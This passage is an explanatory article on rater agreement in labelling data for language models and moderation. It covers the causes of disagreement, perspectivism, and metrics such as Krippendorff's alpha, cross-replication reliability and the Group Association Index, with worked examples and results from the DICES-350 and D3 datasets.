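# Rater Agreement, Vicarious Annotation and the Quality of Labels for Language Models

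## How human labels are made and why raters disagree

Rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same text independently give it the same label. Developers of language models and moderation systems rely on paid raters (also called annotators or crowdworkers) to read comments, chatbot conversations or pairs of answers, and to record whether a text is offensive, toxic or unsafe, or which of two answers is better. Each piece of text is called an item. Raters disagree often, especially about politics and about language that touches on race or gender. Researchers have long treated agreement as the main sign that labels are good, but whether they are right depends a lot on why raters disagree.

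### From one comment to a gold label

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya and colleagues used 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of three US cable news networks. One comment, under a Fox News video, reads: "Pretty soon they will start counting abortions at covid deaths. Fricking Dems". Raters of different political leanings said whether they themselves found each comment offensive (the personal question) and how people of a political leaning they did not share would judge it (the vicarious question).

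Most raters said they personally found this comment offensive. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that all of the Independents, 78% of the Republicans and 66% of the Democrats did so. The lower figure for Democrats is surprising because the comment mocks them.

Most dataset builders would now combine these answers into one, a step called aggregation. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) lists its usual forms as a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for ratings on a scale. The result is the item's gold label, which later users of the dataset treat as the correct answer. (Some writers keep "gold" for expert labels and call a majority label "silver", but "gold" is common for both.) Here the gold label is "offensive". Unless the builders also publish the individual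 ratings, people who download the dataset can't tell that a third of the Democrats disagreed.

The oldest relevant use of such labels is training toxicity classifiers, which learn from labelled comments to score new ones. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered to publishers and platforms for years. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and attributes the closure to newer AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool.

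Developers also use labels to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs, and the designers aggregate the rankings if several people ranked the same outputs. The designers then use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores outputs, and finally adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring outputs. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most of the major papers on RLHF give no figures for rater agreement in their methodology sections.

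The last use is safety testing, in which people judge whether a system's replies are harmful. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses safety ratings from 104 raters on 350 conversations in which people deliberately tried to make a chatbot fail.

Language models now do part of this rating work. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference example at about 1.30 dollars and of a machine-made one at one to two cents. At every matched budget they tried, up to 1,000 dollars, models trained on the machine-made data did at least as well as those trained on the human data. People still had to check the AI judge, so two of the authors judged 50 pairs of responses for each task and compared their verdicts with the AI's. On summaries, the two agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

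Some of the paid human work has moved to professionals, who write model answers and long lists of grading criteria. Mercor, a company that sells such data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). Plain rating work also continues, and one worker in the feature went from writing criteria to judging chatbot conversations for tone and how well the bot followed instructions.

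### Three causes of disagreement

When two raters disagree about whether a comment is offensive, one of them may have been careless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a distracted rater who marks "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" as offensive, although it is fine by the rater's own standards.

Raters may also disagree because the item is ambiguous. "Oh, that's just perfect" could express delight or sarcasm, and without the rest of the conversation even an attentive rater has to guess.

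Raters may also disagree because they have different values. Two people can read "You're being ridiculous" with equal care, understand it the same way, and still disagree about whether belittling someone is offensive.

The disagreement rate, the share of rater pairs who give different labels, is the same in all of these cases. The table gives examples from Chew and colleagues, including a more complicated case in which a rater considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it.

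| Comment | Reason for the split | First round (A / B) | Second round (A / B) | On later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | B slips once | Not / Offensive | Not / Not | B rejects own first answer |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | Ambiguous item | Offensive / Not | Not / Offensive | Neither stands by any answer |
| "You're being ridiculous." | Different values | Offensive / Not | Offensive / Not | Both stand by their answers |
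| "Whatever you say, boss." | B misses sarcasm | Offensive / Not | Offensive / Not | B rejects both own answers |

After one round, every row shows one vote each way. A second round reveals the slip and the ambiguous comment, because a rater's answer changes. It does not distinguish different values from missed sarcasm, since both produce a stable split. To tell those two apart, the raters have to review their answers and say whether they stand by them.

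The same point in symbols: Chew and colleagues describe the label $Y$ that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading of the item that raters in general share, $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's own lasting departure from it, $\beta_j$ is the item's ambiguity, $\rho_i$ covers the rater's general habits (such as missing sarcasm) and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the slip of the moment. If each rater sees each item only once, $\delta_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$ both come down to one unknown per rater and item, and no statistic can pull them apart without some further assumption. One fairly natural assumption is that slips fall on all groups of raters alike while values tend to run in groups. Comparing agreement within and between groups relies on something like this.

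The most direct way to tell errors from real disagreement is to ask the raters again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of 500 items on which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled each item and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written which. A label counts as an error only if the person who gave it now rejects it, so no label is called an error just because few raters chose it. The rule can still misclassify labels. It misses an error when a rater stands by a careless reading, and it wrongly counts one when a rater changes their mind after reading someone else's explanation.

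Few researchers check whether raters agree with themselves over time. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report from work by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some apparent disagreement between raters is therefore presumably inconsistency within individual raters.

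Identifying the cause of disagreement matters because the remedies have little in common. Retraining or removing a rater may fix carelessness, but if a comment lacks context, the builder has to supply it or drop the item. If the instructions are vague, they have to be rewritten. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who took widespread low agreement as a sign of bad work, rejected the labels of large numbers of raters and refused to pay them. Disagreement on that scale more likely comes from the items or the instructions, in which case new raters will do no better.

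### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeating the labelling gives the same result, with the same raters on another day or with different ones. Validity is whether the labels capture what the people who commissioned them wanted to capture. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, and Harvey and colleagues set out to correct the mistake of also treating it as evidence of validity.

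Raters can agree completely and still be wrong. Suppose a moderation team asks five raters to mark comments that threaten somebody, and the raters, in a hurry, all go by swear words. All five mark "Holy shit, what a goal", and none marks "I know which school your kids go to". The ten labels contain no disagreement, and all ten are wrong. They are also perfectly reliable, because five more raters with the same habit would produce the same labels. People whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about labelling projects mentioned a similar habit, in which raters judged the sentiment of a text from keywords instead of reading it.

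The problem can also occur without lazy raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels of people who rated the same summaries. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliability scores of 0.79 and 0.83, but an AI judge that looked strongly validated against one panel showed no correlation with the other. At least one panel must have been a poor measure of what the researchers were interested in, and this could not be detected from either panel's reliability score. The comparison covers a single dataset, partly because few datasets include ratings of the same items by two separate panels.

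### Error to remove or information to keep

The older view of disagreement is that each item has a correct label and that raters who depart from it are making errors. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method based on this view, which estimates the unknown true answers and each rater's error rates together, and many later methods build on it. The best reason for the view is practical. Some paid raters click at random or stop paying attention, and the dataset builder has no answer key to catch them with, so the obvious check is to compare raters with one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives another reason: raters who consistently agree probably share an understanding of the guidelines and will keep applying them in the same way.

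The rival view, perspectivism, treats disagreement as information about the raters and keeps every rater's answer. Xu and Jurgens trace it to Aroyo and Welty, who in 2015 questioned whether crowdsourced labelling has a single truth to find. By 2021, Basile and colleagues were writing of a "perspectivist turn", and in 2023 Cabitza and colleagues formally stated the position. Perspectivism now has a workshop, NLPerspectives, and a recurring competition, Learning with Disagreements. For *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues assembled 46 English datasets that keep individual ratings.

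The best reason for perspectivism is that the outvoted rater may be the one worth listening to. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if the average label is defined as the truth, anyone far from the average counts as biased, even a member of the community under discussion who understands the comment better than the other raters. The majority view among raters also may not match the majority view elsewhere. In a 2016 survey, US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork site, were younger and whiter than the US population. Error alone does not seem to explain the disagreement either. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

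Fleisig and colleagues concede a problem with perspectivism, which is that a builder who keeps every answer also keeps the spam. They suggest mixing in control items so clear-cut that no reasonable person could disagree about them. That should catch random clicking, but probably not raters who pay attention only to the easy items. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic concern that many answers to hard questions of value express no settled preference. If so, keeping those answers preserves very little, and averaging them is no better.

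Neither view can be right for every dataset, because what a split among raters means depends on what the labels are for. Coyne makes this argument about RLHF, and it also applies to moderation. When a company asks raters to apply its written policy, they stand in for the people who wrote it. A rater who departs from the policy has made an error, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct it. When the company wants to know whether the public finds a comment offensive, a split of 66 to 34 is the answer, and a single gold label discards it. Coyne adds that agreement scores should not be used as a quality check in the second case, because raters from a divided public should not be expected to agree.

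## Measuring agreement within and between groups of raters

When 66% of raters call a comment offensive and 34% don't, the disagreement may be between two communities or within each. A single agreement score for the whole pool doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers therefore measure in-group cohesion (how much members of a group agree with one another) and cross-group cohesion (how much they agree with raters outside the group), then check whether randomly formed groups would have similar scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues built GRASP for this purpose, and Pandita and colleagues later applied its metrics to personal and vicarious ratings of political comments.

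A small invented example illustrates the metrics. Three raters in group A and three in group B label four comments as 1 (offensive) or 0 (not offensive).

| Item | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group B is unanimous on three comments and group A on two. Rater A3 gives exactly the same answers as B1 and B2.

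### Agreement inside a group

Each item gives three pairs of raters within a group, so each group has 12 pairs. In group A, 8 of the 12 pairs agree, only about 2 more than would agree if the raters chose their labels by flipping coins.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement among raters of the same item with the disagreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items:

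$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of same-item pairs that differ. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two ratings differ when someone draws them at random from all the group's ratings. With two labels, $n_1$ ones, $n_0$ zeros and $n$ ratings in total,

$$D_e = \frac{2 n_1 n_0}{n(n-1)}$$

Group A gave six ones and six zeros, so $D_e$ is 72/132, or 0.545. Its $D_o$ is 4/12, so its alpha is 0.389. Group B gave five ones and seven zeros, and 2 of its 12 pairs differ, so its alpha is 0.686.

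An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha also handles missing ratings and any number of raters, and that for ratings on a scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Many papers follow a 1977 article by Landis and Koch and describe ranges of the score with words such as "fair" or "substantial". In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) object to fixed cut-offs and propose judging a score against a repeat of the same labelling task with other raters. Their proposal seems right for offensive language, where nobody knows in advance how much a careful group should agree.

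Plurality size is the share of a group's raters who chose its most popular label, averaged over items. If $p_{i\ell}$ is the share of the group that gave item $i$ the label $\ell$, and there are $N$ items,

$$\text{plurality size} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_\ell\, p_{i\ell}$$

For group A this is the average of 1, 2/3, 1 and 2/3, or 0.833. For group B it is 0.917. The metric is useful for people who plan to take a majority vote, since it gives the average share of raters who chose the winning label.

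Negentropy measures how far a group's answers are from an even spread over the possible labels. Entropy is the usual measure of spread in a distribution, and negentropy subtracts it from its maximum so that higher numbers mean more agreement. With $L$ possible labels,

$$\text{negentropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\ln L + \sum_\ell p_{i\ell}\ln p_{i\ell}\Big)$$

where a label that nobody chose adds nothing. With two labels, a unanimous item scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and a two-to-one split only 0.057. Group A averages 0.375 and group B 0.534.

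Negentropy gives much more weight to unanimity than plurality size does. When there are three or more labels, negentropy, unlike plurality size, also depends on how the remaining answers are divided. If 60% of a group answers "safe", plurality size is 0.6 whether the rest all say "unsafe" or divide evenly between "unsafe" and "unsure", but negentropy is 0.43 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

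Neither metric corrects for chance, so a group whose members mark everything "safe" without reading gets the top score on both. Alpha is undefined for such a group because $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both zero. That is arguably the better result, since labels that never vary give no evidence of whether the raters distinguish one item from another.

### Agreement across groups

Cross-replication reliability (XRR) resembles alpha, except that every pair consists of one rater from each group. Wong and colleagues devised it to compare repeats of a labelling task. If group A has $R$ raters, group B has $S$, and $a_{ir}$ and $b_{is}$ are their ratings of item $i$, then

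$$\text{XRR} = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}, \qquad d_o = \frac{1}{NRS}\sum_{i,r,s}[a_{ir}\neq b_{is}], \qquad d_e = \frac{1}{N^2RS}\sum_{i,j,r,s}[a_{ir}\neq b_{js}]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the two ratings differ and 0 if they match. The observed term $d_o$ compares ratings of the same item, while $d_e$ compares every rating by A with every rating by B, regardless of item.

Each of the four comments in the example gives nine cross-group pairs. The labels differ in 3, 6, 0 and 6 of those pairs, so $d_o$ is 15/36, or 0.417. Group A calls comments offensive half of the time and group B 5/12 of the time. The expected disagreement is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7}{12} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{12} = 0.5$, and XRR is 0.167.

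Alpha pools all the ratings to calculate chance agreement, while XRR uses each group's own rate of "offensive" labels. But XRR mixes up two kinds of difference between groups. Two groups might rank comments from mild to vile in the same order, but one might flag the worst half and the other only the worst fifth. If the members of each group agree perfectly with one another, alpha is 1 in both groups. The groups disagree on 30% of comments, against 50% expected by chance, so XRR is 0.4. Groups with the same ranking but different thresholds can therefore get the same XRR as groups with different ideas of what is offensive. Comparing the groups' overall rates of "offensive" labels is an easy check, so people who report XRR should include those rates.

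Voting agreement is the alpha between two groups' majority labels, taken item by item. In the example, A's majority labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and B's are 1, 0, 0, 1. They differ on half of the items and the expected disagreement is 4/7, so the score is 0.125.

That 0.125 is a small-sample effect. The blocs agree on two items out of four, exactly what coin flips would give, and Cohen's kappa, an older chance-corrected score for two raters, is 0 here. (James writes that alpha and Cohen's kappa are equivalent for two raters with complete categorical data. They are close on large datasets, but this example shows they aren't identical: alpha pools the two raters' labels and makes a correction for small samples, and kappa does neither.)

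Because voting agreement uses only the winners, a 51 to 49 majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Voting agreement can also be far higher than XRR, since individual quirks cancel out in a vote. Among the chatbot-safety raters whom Prabhakaran and colleagues studied, men and women have an XRR of 0.175 but a voting agreement of 0.800. A randomly chosen man and woman agree only a little more often than they would by chance, but gold labels chosen by a vote of the men would mostly match those chosen by a vote of the women.

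Cross-negentropy is the counterpart of negentropy for two groups:

$$\text{cross-negentropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\ln L + \sum_\ell p^A_{i\ell}\ln p^B_{i\ell}\Big)$$

Cross-negentropy between groups A and B is high when B's raters concentrate on the labels that A's raters chose. It isn't symmetrical, so swapping A and B can change the result. It also falls when both groups have the same internal split. Two groups that each divide 50 to 50 on every comment have identical distributions of opinion but a cross-negentropy of 0.

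A bigger practical problem is that the formula gives an infinite score when A's raters use a label that nobody in B used. On item 2, two of A's raters say "offensive" and none of B's do, so the formula takes the logarithm of zero and the score is minus infinity. Swapping the groups doesn't help, because B3 says "not offensive" on item 1 and nobody in A does. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every count in the second group, but Prabhakaran and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. With groups as small as three raters, cross-negentropy depends mostly on that constant. Adding 1 to each of B's counts gives −0.06, while adding 0.01 gives −1.31.

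### The Group Association Index

A low XRR on its own doesn't show that two groups see things differently. The items may be so ambiguous that nobody agrees with anybody. The Group Association Index (GAI) deals with this by dividing in-group cohesion by cross-group cohesion. Prabhakaran and colleagues allow any comparable pair of metrics but use alpha and XRR:

$$\text{GAI}(A) = \frac{\alpha_A}{\text{XRR}(A,\ \text{everyone else})}$$

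A value above 1 means members of the group agree with one another more than with outsiders. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, perhaps because the group combines people who have little in common. In the example, GAI is 0.389/0.167 = 2.33 for group A and 0.686/0.167 = 4.11 for group B.

Both groups have the same XRR, so the gap between 2.33 and 4.11 comes entirely from B's better internal agreement. The normalised XRR of Wong and colleagues gives a single number for the distance between two groups. It divides XRR by the geometric mean of the two groups' in-group reliabilities. With alpha as the reliability score, it is 0.32 here.

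A group's GAI can be high because its members agree little with raters outside the group. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected safety ratings of AI-generated images and attributed the high GAI of Black raters to a high XRR and low agreement within the group, but those would produce a low GAI. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) lists the underlying scores, and its GAI values for all ten broad groups match those in the 2025 paper. Black raters have an alpha of 0.257 and an XRR of 0.230, the lowest XRR of any group. White raters have a slightly higher alpha, 0.268, but a lower GAI (1.06 against 1.12) because they also agree more with raters outside their group.

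Prabhakaran and colleagues add a summary for people who recruit raters and have to decide which kinds of diversity to pay for. The Diversity Sensitivity Index (DSI) of a demographic axis, such as age or gender, is the highest GAI among the groups on that axis:

$$\text{DSI} = \max_k\ \text{GAI}(\text{group } k)$$

For the chatbot-safety ratings, it is 1.05 for age, 1.14 for race and 1.26 for race and gender combined, so they recommended recruiting for diversity in race and gender first.

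The DSI should be reported with a warning that dividing the raters more finely will usually raise it, even if the extra divisions mean nothing, because a maximum tends to grow with the number of groups and smaller groups have noisier scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the DSI as significant whenever the highest GAI is significant. But if ten groups had no real differences and their scores were independent, at least one would score in the top 5% of its chance distribution about 40% of the time. The index also leaves out groups with a very low GAI, such as the Asian women in the same data (0.54), although it would also help a recruiter to know which groups have members who agree little with one another.

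### Comparing real groups with shuffled ones

Any two groups of people will differ somewhat, so a GAI of 1.2 needs to be compared with the values that chance would produce. Standard significance tests are a poor choice here because they assume independent observations, and ratings aren't independent.

Suppose a group has three raters and each labels 350 conversations. A standard test would treat the 1,050 labels as independent. But if one rater is strict, a third of the labels lean the same way because of one person. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of labels by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of labels per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation among one rater's labels. If $m$ is 350 and $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 1,050 labels carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. Labels of the same conversation are also related, since a blatant insult pushes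 everyone towards the same answer.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test, which avoids the assumption:

1. Compute the score, for instance alpha, for the real group.
2. Shuffle the raters' demographic profiles at random, leaving every rater's labels untouched. A strict rater stays strict and an insulting conversation stays insulting, but the profile "Latina, aged 25" may now belong to somebody else.
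3. Compute the score again for the raters who now hold the group's profile.
4. Repeat this many times (Pandita and colleagues use 1,000 shuffles) and see where the real score falls among the shuffled ones.

The p-value is the share of shuffled scores beyond the real one. If $s$ is the real score, $s^*$ a shuffled score and $M$ the number of shuffles,

$$p = \begin{cases}\#\{s^* < s\}/M & \text{if } s \text{ is below the median of the shuffled scores}\\[2pt] \#\{s^* > s\}/M & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

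The example is small enough to try every possible shuffle. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six raters as "group A". Raters A1 and A2 gave one identical set of answers, and A3, B1 and B2 (the "trio" below) gave another, so the 20 selections fall into six kinds.

| Raters picked as the group | Selections | Alpha | XRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and one of the trio (like the real A) | 3 | 0.389 | 0.167 | 2.33 |
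| B3 and two of the trio (like the real B) | 3 | 0.686 | 0.167 | 4.11 |
| The whole trio | 1 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 6.00 |
| A1, A2 and B3 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.34 |
| A1 or A2, and two of the trio | 6 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 1.00 |
| A1 or A2, one of the trio, and B3 | 6 | 0.057 | 0.389 | 0.15 |

Group B has a GAI of 4.11, but 4 of the 20 selections give a value at least as high, for a p-value of 0.20. For group A, 7 of the 20 do, for a p-value of 0.35. The XRR of 0.167 is the lowest possible with these raters, and 8 of the 20 selections produce it. Six raters and four comments are too few to support a claim about groups, however large the ratio is.

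These p-values count shuffled scores that tie with the real one, as is usual. Prabhakaran and colleagues' formula counts only shuffled scores strictly beyond the real one, which would give 0.05 for B's GAI and zero for the XRR. With hundreds of items, ties are rare and the difference hardly matters.

At any size, the formula also uses only the tail that the real score falls in, so the 5% threshold applies to each tail separately. If group membership made no difference, about 10% of scores would have a p-value below 0.05. Doubling the p-value corrects this.

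A small p-value means that random groups would rarely get a score this extreme, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. In D3, a dataset of social media comments that more than 4,000 people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness, raters aged 18 to 30 have a clearly significant GAI of just 1.07. James therefore recommends confidence intervals for agreement scores, which show the range of plausible values as well as whether chance is a good explanation.

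### Correcting for many tests

Exploratory studies usually involve many of these tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues scored 20 groups of chatbot-safety raters on seven measures, which makes 140 tests. With a 10% false alarm rate, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results. They found 32, so some of the differences are probably real, but the p-values alone don't show which.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that someone reports as significant. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which

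$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. Take ten tests whose five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the rest above 0.05. All five pass the ordinary threshold. The procedure compares them with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, and only the first three survive.

The correction removes a lot in practice. Of the 32 results for the chatbot-safety raters, 6 survive it. Rastogi and colleagues report 41 GAI values, of which 12 are significant before correction and 3 after. (Correcting the one-tailed p-values of Prabhakaran and colleagues without doubling them also means that the nominal 5% limit on false alarms is really 10%.)

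Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple tests. The argument against correction is that exploratory work is meant to produce leads, and a strict threshold discards real ones, especially for small groups, whose scores are noisy. It is also unclear whether a correction should cover all the tests in a table or all those in a paper. Prabhakaran and colleagues report both levels of significance and let the reader choose. Pandita and colleagues make no correction and treat p-values as a relative guide to which results deserve attention.

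Either approach is defensible if readers know how many tests were run. An uncorrected result is enough to justify a follow-up study with more raters from the group, but not to conclude that Latino raters or Independents see safety differently from other people. Readers tend to draw that conclusion from a starred number in a table.

### Where the scores mislead

When a label is rare, alpha can be very low even though raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters read 100 comments and each flags five as offensive, with one flagged comment in common. They agree on 92 comments, but alpha is only 0.16, because two people each flagging 5% of comments at random would agree on about 90. If the raters had no flagged comment in common, they would agree on 90 and alpha would be slightly negative.

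Cohen's kappa behaves in the same way. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of scores for legal summaries match exactly 78.6% of the time and never differ by more than one point, yet kappa is −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator gave every instance the same label. This is because when one annotator's labels never vary, expected agreement equals observed agreement, whatever labels the other annotator gives.

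Many researchers regard such scores as artefacts. *Exposía* (2026), which deals with grading student writing, relies mainly on a form of raw agreement and uses alpha to diagnose problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* also reports Gwet's AC1, which replaces the expected agreement in kappa with a quantity that stays small when one label dominates. For two labels, this quantity is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the overall share of one label. AC1 for the two raters above is 0.91.

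But AC1 would still be 0.89 if the two raters had flagged none of the same comments. Together, such raters are useless to a moderation team that wants to find offensive comments, and an alpha near zero describes their work better. The 90% raw agreement is more useful to a team that mainly wants to know how often a second rater would change a label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa, which takes little effort and lets readers see when a label's rarity is affecting the coefficients.

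The same issue affects how to read GRASP's own results. For the chatbot-safety data, alpha is mostly around 0.2 while plurality size is around 0.7. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the imbalance between "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which is about two to one. A simpler explanation is that both measures show low agreement, since a large group that labelled at random in those proportions would have a plurality size of about 0.67.

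Plurality size and negentropy rise as the number of raters per item falls, even if the raters' true level of agreement stays the same. With only one rater, for example, the plurality is always 100%. The table shows the average scores for raters who flip a fair coin for every item, so their true level of agreement is the same at every group size.

| Raters per item | Plurality size | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|
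| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.00 |

D3 seems to contain a real case. Its published column for plurality size has values as low as 0.15, which is impossible because the larger of two blocs can't be smaller than half. The true values appear to be in the next column, headed "plurality agreement". If so, plurality size is about 0.70 for men and for women but 0.98 for the 41 raters who gave their gender as "other". Those 41 raters were spread over 4,554 comments and would seldom have rated the same one, so the 0.98 isn't evidence that they share an outlook.

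Shuffling doesn't always remove this problem. It keeps each group's total size the same, but when different raters see different items, it can change how many of the group's members rate each item. In the data of Pandita and colleagues, plurality size and negentropy rise under shuffling where groups have few raters per item. A real group can then look unusually divided just because it had more raters per item than its shuffled versions. Alpha is safer because items with only one rating from the group contribute no pairs.

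Because GAI divides by XRR, a small change in the ratings can change a group's GAI a lot when XRR is near zero, even if only the other group's ratings change. If B3 had called item 1 offensive like everyone else, XRR would double to 0.333 and group A's GAI would drop from 2.33 to 1.17. If B2 had instead joined B3 in calling it inoffensive, XRR would be zero and GAI undefined.

Wong and colleagues found a real example in their dataset of 4 million judgements of facial expressions. For the label "contentment", two pools of raters have in-group scores of 0.449 and 0.636, but the XRR between them is −0.034. Each pool has a consistent idea of what contentment looks like, and the two ideas are apparently unrelated. This is about as strong a group difference as one could find, yet GAI is −13 for one pool and −19 for the other, which seems to mean that raters agree less within their pool than across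 pools. The normalised XRR is −0.06, which correctly indicates no agreement between the pools beyond chance. It remains interpretable because XRR is in the numerator. Authors who prefer GAI should at least report alpha and XRR next to it.

**The chance level of GAI is not always 1.** Prabhakaran and colleagues give 1 as the baseline, and the median GAI in the 20 selections above is 1, but the formula does not guarantee this. When Pandita and colleagues shuffled group memberships for vicarious ratings, the median GAI was about 1.2 in some comparisons and 0.92 in another. A GAI of 1.1 would be lower than expected by chance in the first case and higher in the second, although in both cases it would usually be read as showing that the group agrees more with itself than with others. The permutation test still works because it compares the real score with the shuffled scores, not with 1. Papers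 that report GAI should also report the shuffled median.

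## Which groups agree when raters speak for themselves

Prabhakaran et al. and Pandita et al. used these metrics on four sets of personal ratings. Most of the group differences they found are small, and several change direction from one dataset to another. Even where groups clearly differ on average, a rater's group is usually a poor predictor of how they will label a text.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

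DICES-350 is the set of 350 chatbot conversations described earlier. Its creators recruited 123 raters in the US and dropped 19 as unreliable. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations for 16 kinds of harm, such as unfair bias and misinformation. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rater's overall label for a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered "unsafe" for any of the 16 harms.

| Group | Raters | Alpha | XRR | GAI |
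|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| Latino raters | 22 | 0.215† | 0.189† | 1.139† |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159† | 0.908 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218† | 0.173 | 1.262‡ |
| White women | 16 | 0.114† | 0.152† | 0.752† |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213† | 0.188 | 1.130† |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238† | 0.199‡ | 1.196† |
| Asian men | 12 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 1.024 |
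| Asian women | 9 | 0.073† | 0.134† | 0.540† |

† p below 0.05. ‡ Also significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Agreement doesn't differ significantly by age or gender alone. It differs slightly by race, mainly for Latino raters, and most by race and gender combined. White raters as a whole have a low alpha, but White men agree with one another about twice as much as White women do. The gap in agreement between Asian men and Asian women is even larger.

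The table also shows that these results depend on few people. Four of the six results that remain significant after the correction concern White men, and there were only nine White men. Nine raters chosen at random would rarely give results like these, but another nine White men could easily have a very different GAI.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the cohesion of White men to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This preference explains much of the group's high plurality size (0.835), since nine people labelling at random in those proportions would score about 0.76. It explains the group's alpha less well, which corrects for uneven label use and is still among the highest in the table.

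Asian women agree with outsiders nearly twice as much as with one another, and Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups with different views. A larger set of chatbot ratings, which includes DICES-350 and raters from India, provides some support for this. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women less likely. If the nine Asian women in DICES-350 came from both backgrounds, one would expect a low alpha.

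Race and age are also correlated in DICES-350. Of the 25 White raters, 18 were Generation X or older, while 13 of the 23 Black raters were Generation Z. Some of the apparent racial differences could therefore be generational. Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't test race and age together because some groups would have been too small.

### Offensiveness ratings from eight regions

D3 has far more raters but much less overlap between them. Its 4,309 raters come from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each rater scored about 35 of the 4,554 social media posts from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive). Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as "offensive".

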